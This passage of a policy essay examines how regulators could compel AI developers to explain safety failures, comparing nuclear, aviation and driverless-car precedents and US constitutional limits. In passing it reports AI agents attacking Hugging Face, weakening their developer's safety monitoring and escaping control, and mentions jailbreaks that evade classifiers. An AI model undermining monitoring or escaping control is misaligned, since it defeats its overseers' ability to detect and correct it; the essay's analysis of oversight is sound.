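Trump stated the administration's general objection in the June order, refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". On this view, a country that makes its developers wait for officials will lose its lead to one that doesn't. Some in industry prefer to organise security themselves. Goryachev reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other firms formed an AI security alliance in late July, before the White House reviewed its framework with developers. BGR called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point" but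 expected disagreement even about the length of the 30-day window.

Delay is a serious problem when companies release new models every few months. A law that made developers wait for approval would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones, and slow officials could make the delay much longer. Requiring developers to answer questions need not delay a release, because a developer can sell a model while it explains how it protects the weights. Most of what a regulator needs should already be in the company's files.

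The export order against Fable 5 showed that American developers can face delays under the voluntary approach too. Sacks reportedly objected to a voluntary review in May but was defending the order by mid-June. An administration with no established way to get an explanation may restrict the model instead, which burdens the developer far more than answering questions would.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, with safeguards against arbitrary use of that power. He supports more compulsory regulation than the administration wants, but with more procedural protection than Lutnick gave him.

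How much a developer would have to explain under such a power depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the developer must show that a model is safe before selling it, the law is in effect a licensing system and the developer must volunteer everything that might persuade the officials. If the officials must show that the model is unsafe, the developer can wait for them to make their case, and they will need separate powers to demand documents and test the model, like those the European Commission has.

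## What operators must explain in nuclear power, aviation and driverless cars

Governments can already stop a nuclear reactor, an aircraft type or a fleet of driverless cars, and the operator must then satisfy officials before resuming. In each industry, a company has given officials a false or incomplete account of a safety problem. These cases show how much a legal duty to explain helps when a company is reluctant to explain.

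### The duties of a reactor operator

An American company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a power reactor. The NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* requires the licence holder to submit written statements, under oath or affirmation, whenever the NRC demands them to help decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence.

The NRC can use this power without suspecting the operator of anything. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, it prepared letters under it to the licensees of all 104 American power reactors. The NRC wanted them to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards and to inspect their plants on foot to check that existing requirements were met, so that it could decide whether to take further action.

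Before sending a request for information, the NRC must prepare its own reasons and make sure that the safety significance of the issue justifies the burden on the operator. A senior official must approve that justification. Neither requirement applies to a request that only checks whether an operator is complying with the existing terms of its licence.

The NRC's *Requirements for Oath or Affirmation* says the main purpose of the oath is to make the signer more aware of the legal obligation to tell the truth. The oath also gives investigators a named person to question if the answer turns out to be false. The NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* requires everything an operator tells the agency, sworn or not, to be complete and accurate in all material respects. An operator that identifies information with significant implications for public safety must also report it to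 the agency within two working days, but an operator that never identifies the information as significant does not break this second duty.

Other duties begin with an event. The telephone deadlines in the eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, from the government's online edition of federal regulations, include:

- **one hour** after declaring an emergency, or after an emergency departure from the plant's technical specifications, which are the operating limits in its licence;
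- **four hours** for a shutdown that those limits require, or for a safety matter about which the operator plans a news release or informs another agency;
- **eight hours** for a seriously degraded safety barrier, or a condition that could have stopped an essential safety system from working.

Under the four-hour rule, the NRC should not learn of an accident from a press release, which is roughly how California learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The eight-hour rule covers near misses even if nobody was hurt, whereas three of California's four definitions of a critical safety incident require harm.

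While the event continues, the operator must report the results of its assessments, whether its response is working, and any plant behaviour it does not understand. A similar duty to report unexplained behaviour would be very useful in AI. OpenAI, for example, would have had to tell a regulator that it could not explain why its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

The operator must submit the full explanation in writing within 60 days. The eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires it to give the cause of each failure or human error, if known, and say how it discovered the problem. The operator must also assess the safety consequences, including which backup systems were available, describe what it will do to prevent a repeat, and mention similar events at the same plant. The account must be clear to readers who know reactors in general but not this one. If the event was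 unusually complex or significant, the NRC can demand more information.

A nuclear plant operator doesn't have to explain in an incident report why it had thought its safeguards were good enough. It made that argument when it applied for its licence, and the NRC has it on file. An AI regulator would usually have no earlier argument to compare with an incident report.

The rules for changing a nuclear safety programme are also stricter than California's, which let an AI developer change its framework first and justify the change afterwards. A reactor operator that wants to reduce the commitments in its quality assurance programme must first send the NRC the change, the reason for it, and why it believes the programme would still meet the required criteria. If the NRC doesn't respond within 60 days, the operator can treat the change as accepted. This prevents slow officials from blocking a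 change indefinitely, but it lets some changes through without a proper review. The NRC is stricter about physical security, where an operator needs its approval for any change that makes its security plan less effective.

The agency has also stationed resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, normally at least two per site. Its regulations give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

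The NRC is now rewriting many of its rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that a September proposal would update the reporting of non-emergency events and defects, and reduce routine reporting. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) had set 23 November as the date for a final rule, but the proposal came out about four months late. An agency manual had already listed reducing unnecessary reports on events of little safety significance as one of the NRC's aims. So even a regulator with decades of experience can find that it has asked for too much. The NRC has still kept the basic duty to provide complete and accurate information, which the eCFR's *§ 53.070 Completeness and accuracy of information* repeats in the newer framework for licensing reactors.

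### Davis-Besse

In the 1990s, some reactors began to crack where nozzles for the control rods pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A broken nozzle could shoot out under pressure and let the cooling water escape. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded in August 2001 by requiring operators to report how susceptible their plants were, what they had done to detect cracks and what they planned to do next. Any operator that did not plan to inspect the lid by the end of the year had to justify running the reactor beyond that date.

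FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a shutdown scheduled for early 2002. In five letters, it argued that its past inspections were good enough to show that the plant would be safe until then. Prosecutors later alleged that the letters falsely claimed staff had completed corrosion procedures and had inspected parts of the lid that they could not inspect. They also accused two employees of supplying photographs with misleading captions. The NRC let the plant run until mid-February.

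Workers then found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid, where leaking coolant had corroded the steel. Martin Virgilio, a senior NRC official, said the hole had posed a threat to the public. According to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*, he also believed the plant's safety systems would have averted a disaster if they had worked properly.

The NRC had asked the right question and had the power to act on a poor answer. Its staff drafted an order in November 2001 to shut the plant down, but the agency never issued it. In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general concluded that officials had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem, when they should have asked whether the operator had given reasonable assurance of safety. The inspector general also found that the cost of a shutdown to the company had influenced them. Although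 FirstEnergy formally had to justify running the reactor, in practice the NRC took on the burden of justifying a shutdown.

The resident inspectors also did not stop the corrosion, which had been developing for years in a building that inspectors could enter. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the NRC's inspections had produced inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant's condition.

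The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million so that prosecutors would defer a criminal case. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) called the sum a record. FirstEnergy admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations. The Department of Justice said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had made by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. That revenue is a sensible minimum for the penalty, because a smaller fine would have left the deception profitable.

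Prosecutors also charged two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a former contractor, Rodney Cook. Siemaszko said his managers had rejected his calls to clean the reactor, according to The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine*. Juries convicted Geisen in 2007 and Siemaszko in 2008, and both received probation. Cook was acquitted. None of the three was a senior executive, so the personal consequences of the duty of truthfulness were harshest for people who helped to prepare the answers.

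### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

An airliner cannot carry American passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The manufacturer must then report certain failures, malfunctions and defects under section 21.3 of the aviation regulations. These include fires caused by equipment, engine failures, and flight control faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. The manufacturer must report within 24 hours of determining that the failure is reportable. If an accident shows that a design is unsafe, the FAA can require the manufacturer to report the results of its own investigation and what it proposes to do.

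Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much depends on the manufacturer's judgement. In 2017 Boeing's engineers found that a cockpit alert was not working on most of the aircraft. The alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the oncoming air gave different readings. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later software update. It told the FAA only after a MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people.

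A more serious omission concerned MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. Boeing first told the FAA that it operated only in an unusual high-speed manoeuvre. Engineers later extended it to low speeds, including those just after take-off. In its 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots learned of the change in 2016 and deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. That group removed MCAS from its final report, and the airlines' manuals and training also omitted it.

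Boeing had a commercial reason to want little pilot training for the MAX. It had marketed the MAX as a plane that pilots of older 737s could fly after a short computer course, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator training.

According to the same agreement, other Boeing employees had disclosed the extended software to the FAA officials who were judging whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards, but those officials did not tell the training group. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to disconnected groups. A company can therefore disclose a fact to a regulator without explaining it to the officials who need it. Something similar could easily happen with AI in the United States, where one part of the Commerce Department tests models and another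 controls their export.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew much more but let the MAX keep flying. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. The agency thought new instructions to pilots would be enough until Boeing finished a software update. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

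### What Boeing had to show before flights resumed

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most other countries had. Its emergency order cited new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking, which indicated similarities between the two crashes. The order was short, but anyone could read the reason and compare it with the facts. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave a reason but no supporting facts.

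Boeing took twenty months to return the aircraft to service. It had to redesign MCAS so that the system compared both sensors, activated only once per event, and never overpowered a pilot pulling on the controls. Boeing also had to repair the missing alert, separate some wiring and revise the emergency checklists. Airlines had to train their pilots in a simulator, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid, and test-fly each aircraft before it carried passengers.

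The FAA tested these changes itself rather than relying on Boeing's description. In June 2019 its pilots found another problem while testing the new software in a simulator, and Boeing had to fix that too. FAA pilots flew certification tests a year later, and the head of the agency, Steve Dickson, also flew the aircraft. In August 2020 the agency published a summary of its technical review and a draft of the required changes. It then took public comments before lifting the order in November, so other pilots and engineers could object to the explanation before the aircraft was cleared to fly.

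By comparison, Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale in eighteen days by adding a new classifier and making promises. A shorter process was reasonable because a classifier is much quicker to change than an aircraft, and nobody had died. But Boeing knew which faults it had to correct, and the FAA published the evidence that Boeing had corrected them. In Anthropic's case, senators were still asking Lutnick for his criteria in August.

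Congress also changed the law in December 2020 to require manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about any system that can move an airliner's controls without direct input from the pilot. This response is narrow but good, because a company cannot easily claim to have overlooked a subject named in the statute.

### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with their agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, about $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

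In May 2024, a few months after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because he objected to how the parties would choose an independent monitor.

In May 2025 the department then reached an agreement with Boeing that spared the company a conviction. Boeing admitted conspiring to obstruct the FAA group, and agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion and to hire its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to protect the flying public, but concluded that he could not refuse the request.

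Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, who had written to a colleague in 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that the company was using him as a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in 2022. It is hard to convict a person for a false explanation when knowledge is spread among a large company's staff. Requiring the company to give complete information avoids part of this problem, because the regulator doesn't have to show what any one employee knew.

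### Confidential reports in aviation

Punishment gives people a reason to be accurate when they speak, but also a reason to keep quiet about mistakes that nobody else has noticed. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

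The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of that accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report anything that worried them, including their own errors. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots did not trust the FAA, which could take away their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the public database, and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards. The system has received more than two million reports.

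In return, the FAA offers limited protection. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days.

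The protection doesn't excuse recklessness. It applies only to individuals, so an airline cannot use it to escape a penalty for bad maintenance. Under a separate programme, the FAA generally doesn't fine an airline if it discloses its own violation before the agency finds out, and then fixes it.

Voluntary reports to NASA cannot replace mandatory ones. Because they come from volunteers, they cannot show how often something happens, and officials cannot question the writer later because the name has been removed. Boeing's technical pilots would have been unlikely to report their own deception to NASA. The system works best for honest mistakes and confusing procedures, which mandatory rules with high reporting thresholds miss.

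### The Cruise collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It needed a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate without a driver, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. On 2 October 2023 a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

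Cruise met officials the next day. Its staff knew about the dragging, which was the most important fact, but did not mention it. They intended officials to see it for themselves in a video. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the whole video but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it clearly. The firm found no deliberate plan to deceive them, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

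The DMV obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The Public Utilities Commission suspended its own permit for Cruise the same day. The DMV's two main grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The second ground is valuable to a regulator because officials can establish fairly quickly that a company left something out, while proving that a driving system is unsafe might take months.

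Cruise later paid small fines. It paid the Public Utilities Commission $112,500 in 2024. It also paid $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, for crash reports that left out the dragging, and accepted extra reporting duties. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, again in a deferred prosecution.

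The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. The chief executive resigned within a month, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the collision was probably not the only reason.

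### The federal crash-reporting order

Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not license cars before they go on sale. No federal standard yet measures how well a computer drives. In 2021 the agency used its existing investigative powers to issue a standing order requiring named companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance.

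When the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, the company had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update. A relaxed version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order took effect in June 2025. It gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is struck while walking or cycling. Operators of fully automated vehicles must report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

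A longer deadline may produce better first reports, since a company knows little right after a crash. It would not have helped with Cruise, whose staff knew about the dragging before they met officials. Under the order, companies mostly report facts, such as the speed, the location, the injuries and a short narrative. They don't have to explain why the software made the car pull over. NHTSA must open an investigation to ask that, and it can then demand documents and force a recall. Companies can ask the agency to keep the narrative from the public as confidential business information, which Tesla has often done.

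### Licensing before operation

Licensing does the most to make operators explain themselves. An operator has to make its case before it starts operating, so officials can check any later explanation against what it said then. The regulator can also suspend the licence, which costs the operator more than almost any fine, since it loses money every day until it gives an adequate explanation.

Frontier developers in the United States need no licence to release a model, so an official who wants an explanation must apply pressure another way, as Lutnick did with export law. NHTSA's order is a more useful precedent for a government that does not want to license AI. It requires prompt reports from a whole industry, backed by fines and the power to recall, but does not require companies to get permission before selling. An AI regulator would need a statute granting it similar powers.

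Licensing may be indispensable when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. The FAA could ground the MAX, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, because someone still controlled the product. A developer cannot recall copies of published weights, so any explanation that might change the decision to publish has to come before release.

### Agreed technical standards

A reactor operator knows when to report because technical specifications set the plant's operating limits. If the operator goes outside them, it files a report, with narrow exceptions, even if nothing broke. AI has no agreed limits of this kind.

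An AI regulator could borrow the NRC's method without waiting for a standard by requiring large developers to report every departure from their own published frameworks. Officials would then learn about failures before anyone was hurt. But a developer with a vague framework would have little to report. The NRC avoids this problem by approving each plant's limits. An AI regulator could approve developers' frameworks in the same way only if it had the staff to judge them.

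Standards also become outdated. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains that the NRC's present criteria for reactor sites suit large water-cooled plants better than the smaller designs companies now want to build. In July the agency proposed risk- and performance-based alternatives to many of its prescriptive rules. Reactor designs change over decades and AI models over months, so a detailed AI standard would be out of date much sooner. A rule that developers must justify their safeguards against a stated risk should stay useful longer than a list of required safeguards.

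### Expert inspectors

The recent proposal to place examiners inside AI companies resembles the NRC's resident inspector program. It may be easier to staff, because the United States has reactors at more than fifty sites but only a handful of frontier developers. But the examiners' work would be harder, because a reactor has one control room, while engineers at an AI company can change a model from anywhere and run it in several data centres at once.

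Access alone is not enough for a regulator to catch a safety problem. At Davis-Besse, inspectors were on site and the company had records of the boric acid deposits, but nobody at the NRC put the evidence together. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the agency's behalf, largely because the agency did not have enough engineers. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that some of these employees had failed to pass on safety concerns about the MAX. AI regulators may also be tempted to delegate work to developers' employees, since developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models.

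Confidential reporting could reveal some problems that inspectors miss. An engineer who accidentally gave a test model internet access, and noticed in time, currently has no reason to tell the government. A body without enforcement powers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could collect such reports, as NASA does from pilots. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. A report about an unreleased model with unusual abilities might point to a single company and a team of ten people.

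### Secrets that lose their value

When the FAA published how Boeing had repaired MCAS, other manufacturers and airlines could learn from the mistake, and doing so did not help anyone crash an aircraft. Much of what an AI developer would have to explain would help attackers, however. An attacker could use a precise account of which requests a classifier misses to get past it, and a spy could use a list of the people who can read a model's weights to decide whom to approach.

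Nuclear power is also the best precedent for handling secret security information. Reactor operators must protect their plants against armed attack, and the NRC requires them to keep security plans and related information from unauthorised disclosure. The agency reads the plans and inspects the plants, but the public does not see the details. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to limit who receives an explanation, but not to withhold it from the regulator.

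The comparison with nuclear plants is weaker when information leaks, because an AI developer can undo less of the damage. If a plant's security plan becomes public, the plant can move its guards and change its locks. A developer can retrain a classifier, but it cannot make a competitor forget a training method or take back stolen weights. An AI regulator should therefore collect as little of this information as it can and read the most sensitive parts on the developer's premises.

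Some information also needs to stay secret only temporarily. Details of a jailbreak are much less dangerous once the developer has blocked it. Anthropic published its account of Amazon's technique only after it could block the technique. A law could require developers to tell officials about such a flaw immediately and the public once they have fixed it. It could also set a deadline by which the developer must publish or explain why it still cannot.

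## Constitutional and legal limits on forcing an explanation

A reactor operator accepts a duty to explain as a condition of its licence. Frontier developers in the United States have accepted no such condition, so they can ask a court to block a demand for an explanation. Their objections would rest mostly on the Constitution and the law of evidence, which protect some kinds of explanation much better than others.

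### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects companies too. The outcome usually depends on how strictly the court examines the law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards, including strict and intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny is the default for a law that dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, such as advertising, and ask whether the law directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

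The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, if they are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

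In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court made that standard harder for governments to use. California had required some pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The notice was accurate, but the Court found that abortion was a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that a true statement can be too controversial for the government to require.

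The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to a California law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, the law required social media platforms to report how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and other categories, and to provide statistics on the posts they had flagged in each. The judges suggested that California could require a platform to disclose its existing policies, but this law also made companies take positions on politically fraught subjects, using categories the state had chosen.

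Most of California's SB 53 is relatively safe from constitutional challenge. A large AI developer writes its own safety framework, and the law's loose wording about the contents makes it easier to defend, because the state isn't telling the developer what to conclude. A developer has better grounds for objecting to the duty to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, because there it has to express an opinion about what might happen.

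### Published opinions about risk

The Ninth Circuit considered a similar duty on 9 November 2026 in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges allowed California to make companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because this is factual information relevant to investors. But they held that the state probably could not require reports on emissions by a company's suppliers and customers, or on the financial risks that climate change poses to the company.

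The judges' reasoning about financial risk, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), matters most for AI. A company would have had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should influence its strategy. The judges regarded these as value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject. They applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

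A developer could describe SB 53's risk summaries in much the same way. The summaries concern events that have never happened, and people disagree sharply about how likely those events are. The subject is also politically contested. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A developer could add that catastrophic misuse, like the emissions of a company's suppliers, is mostly the conduct of third parties.

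California has reasonable answers to both arguments. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise assessments it made under its own framework, and those summaries mostly describe tests on its own product. The rate at which a model helped testers design a weapon is a fact, even if any estimate of the chance that a terrorist will use the model is an opinion. Strangers may misuse Fable 5, but Anthropic runs the classifiers meant to stop them. The state also has a more urgent interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing investors.

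The state's evidence may be a bigger problem than its legal theory. In *Sanchez*, the judges credited studies finding that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under the kind of mandatory reporting they allowed. California has no comparable measurement of whether published AI frameworks reduce catastrophic risk, and the first such report is barely a year old. The *Sanchez* judges also rejected the state's claim that it was correcting misleading statements, because the record did not support that claim. The record in an AI case could be stronger on this point if the Attorney General proves that OpenAI publicly disclosed only a third of its losses of control.

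*Sanchez* is a preliminary ruling, so the judges decided only which side was likely to win. WilmerHale expected the losing parties to seek further review, possibly by the Supreme Court. Until a higher court changes the ruling, a state that wants its AI law to survive in California's federal courts should ask companies to publish what they did and measured, and avoid making them publish predictions.

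### Reports that only officials read

A requirement to file incident reports is usually easier for the government to defend against a First Amendment challenge if the developer reports only to a state office and not to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment fund objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission what shares it held. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the fund, partly because it had to disclose its holdings only to the agency. If every compulsory form had to pass strict scrutiny, the government could not require tax returns or accident reports.

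Requiring a company to write an explanation can still raise a First Amendment problem when the explanation is kept confidential. California once required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessment to the Attorney General on request. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny even though the assessments were confidential. The state could not explain why confidentiality made the First Amendment irrelevant when the law still forced businesses to write the assessments. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges objected to making businesses "opine on" harmful content.

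This could affect a confidential safety case, which is largely an opinion supported by evidence. But the children's law required businesses to judge which lawful speech was harmful and then limit it. Asking a developer how it protects model weights does not require it to judge anyone's speech. Questions about classifiers come closer to doing so, because classifiers control which answers a user can read. A developer might argue that officials are using those questions to influence what its model tells people.

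Drug companies and reactor operators routinely give regulators long opinions about safety, and nobody seriously calls this compelled speech. One reason is that the government is regulating a product and uses the explanation to decide whether the product meets a standard. An AI law that required adequate security and asked for evidence of it in confidence might therefore be safer from constitutional challenge than a law that required only public disclosure, even though some legislators chose transparency because it seemed milder.

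### The lawsuits against AI disclosure laws

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 in court. The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, which the Supreme Court has used only in cases about misleading advertising, and thought it was too early to tell whether California had asked for more than it needed. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later, as Sokhansanj and Arnold report.

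On appeal, California called the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could nullify other disclosure laws, including future ones. *Sanchez* makes such a ruling somewhat less likely, because a list of a developer's own data sources looks much more like a factory's measured emissions than like a forecast of climate risk. But a ruling for California would not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, because a summary of training data, unlike the disclosures SB 53 requires,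 contains no assessment of catastrophic risk.

xAI made a similar argument in April 2026 against a Colorado law on AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. It said the law compelled speech on contentious public issues, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July.

### Demands for records and inspections

A company can invoke the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches when a regulator wants its files, but the amendment gives little protection against an ordinary written demand. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to file reports showing how they were complying with a court decree on pricing. The Supreme Court upheld the order over the producers' objection that it was a fishing expedition, and said that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking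 the law. The inquiry must still be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

Most questions about model security would pass this test if a statute put the subject within the agency's authority. A request for the test results behind a named model's release is specific and relevant. A demand for every message employees have ever written about safety would probably be too broad, though a judge would normally narrow it rather than reject it. A developer would have a better chance of success by challenging the agency's authority, especially against the Commerce Department's subpoenas, which serve only to enforce export law.

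A company must also have a chance to object before it is punished for refusing. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule 5–4 because owners could not first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. The government can easily meet this requirement by sending a subpoena and letting the company contest it. California's subpoena to OpenAI works roughly this way.

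Regular reports can raise the same problem. New York City required home-rental platforms such as Airbnb to hand over monthly data on nearly all their local bookings. A federal judge suspended the law in 2019 because it demanded so much private data without review. An AI regulator that required every developer's complete monitoring logs each month would invite a similar challenge. SB 53's quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments are far narrower. The Supreme Court also upheld compulsory bank reports on large transactions in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974).

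Inspectors normally need a company's consent or a warrant to enter its premises. The main exception is for closely regulated businesses, whose owners can expect little privacy from the government. In *Patel*, the Court counted only four industries in this category: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities had long licensed and inspected them.

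AI development probably does not qualify for inspection without a warrant today. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no American law sets detailed rules for how a developer must run its laboratory. The industry could still qualify later, since the Supreme Court said in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections, that it would be absurd if a new industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant. Whether an industry qualifies depends on whether the rules are thorough enough that the owner knows inspectors will come, and on what limits the inspectors' discretion.

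A government that wants to place examiners inside AI companies has two good ways to meet this objection. It can write a detailed inspection scheme modeled on nuclear regulation, or make access a condition of something the developer wants, such as a federal contract. Without either, the examiner can still apply for a warrant, which a judge can grant under a neutral inspection plan without evidence that the company has broken the law.

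### Self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment lets people, but not companies, refuse to give testimony that might help convict them of a crime. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a businessman who controlled two small companies refused to hand over their records because doing so might incriminate him personally. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against him because he held the records on the companies' behalf, but it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he had handed them over.

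OpenAI therefore could not refuse to produce its agents' logs on the ground that the logs might show a computer crime. It also could not avoid written questions by assigning them to an employee who would refuse to answer. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Court said that a company must appoint someone who can answer for it without risking self-incrimination.

Individual employees keep their own privilege against self-incrimination. An engineer facing prosecution for knowingly turning off a sandbox's monitoring could decline to say why. This is one of the few places where American law protects reasons much better than facts, since records may show that someone changed a setting but not why. Prosecutors can compel the testimony by granting immunity, but that makes it harder to convict the person who probably knows most.

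Companies have a little more protection in Europe. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a case about a suspected cartel among plastics producers, the European Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to supply facts and documents, even if they help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force the company to give answers that admit the infringement. The court accepted questions about meetings and who had attended them, and annulled some that asked about the purpose of the companies' actions.

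OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to use *Orkem* to avoid saying how many times a model escaped and what it reached. They would have a better objection if the Commission asked why they had failed to maintain adequate cybersecurity, because the question assumes the breach that the Commission has to prove. The Commission can usually avoid that objection by asking what measures were in place on a given day, who approved them and what documents recorded the approval, then drawing its own conclusion.

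### Trade secrets

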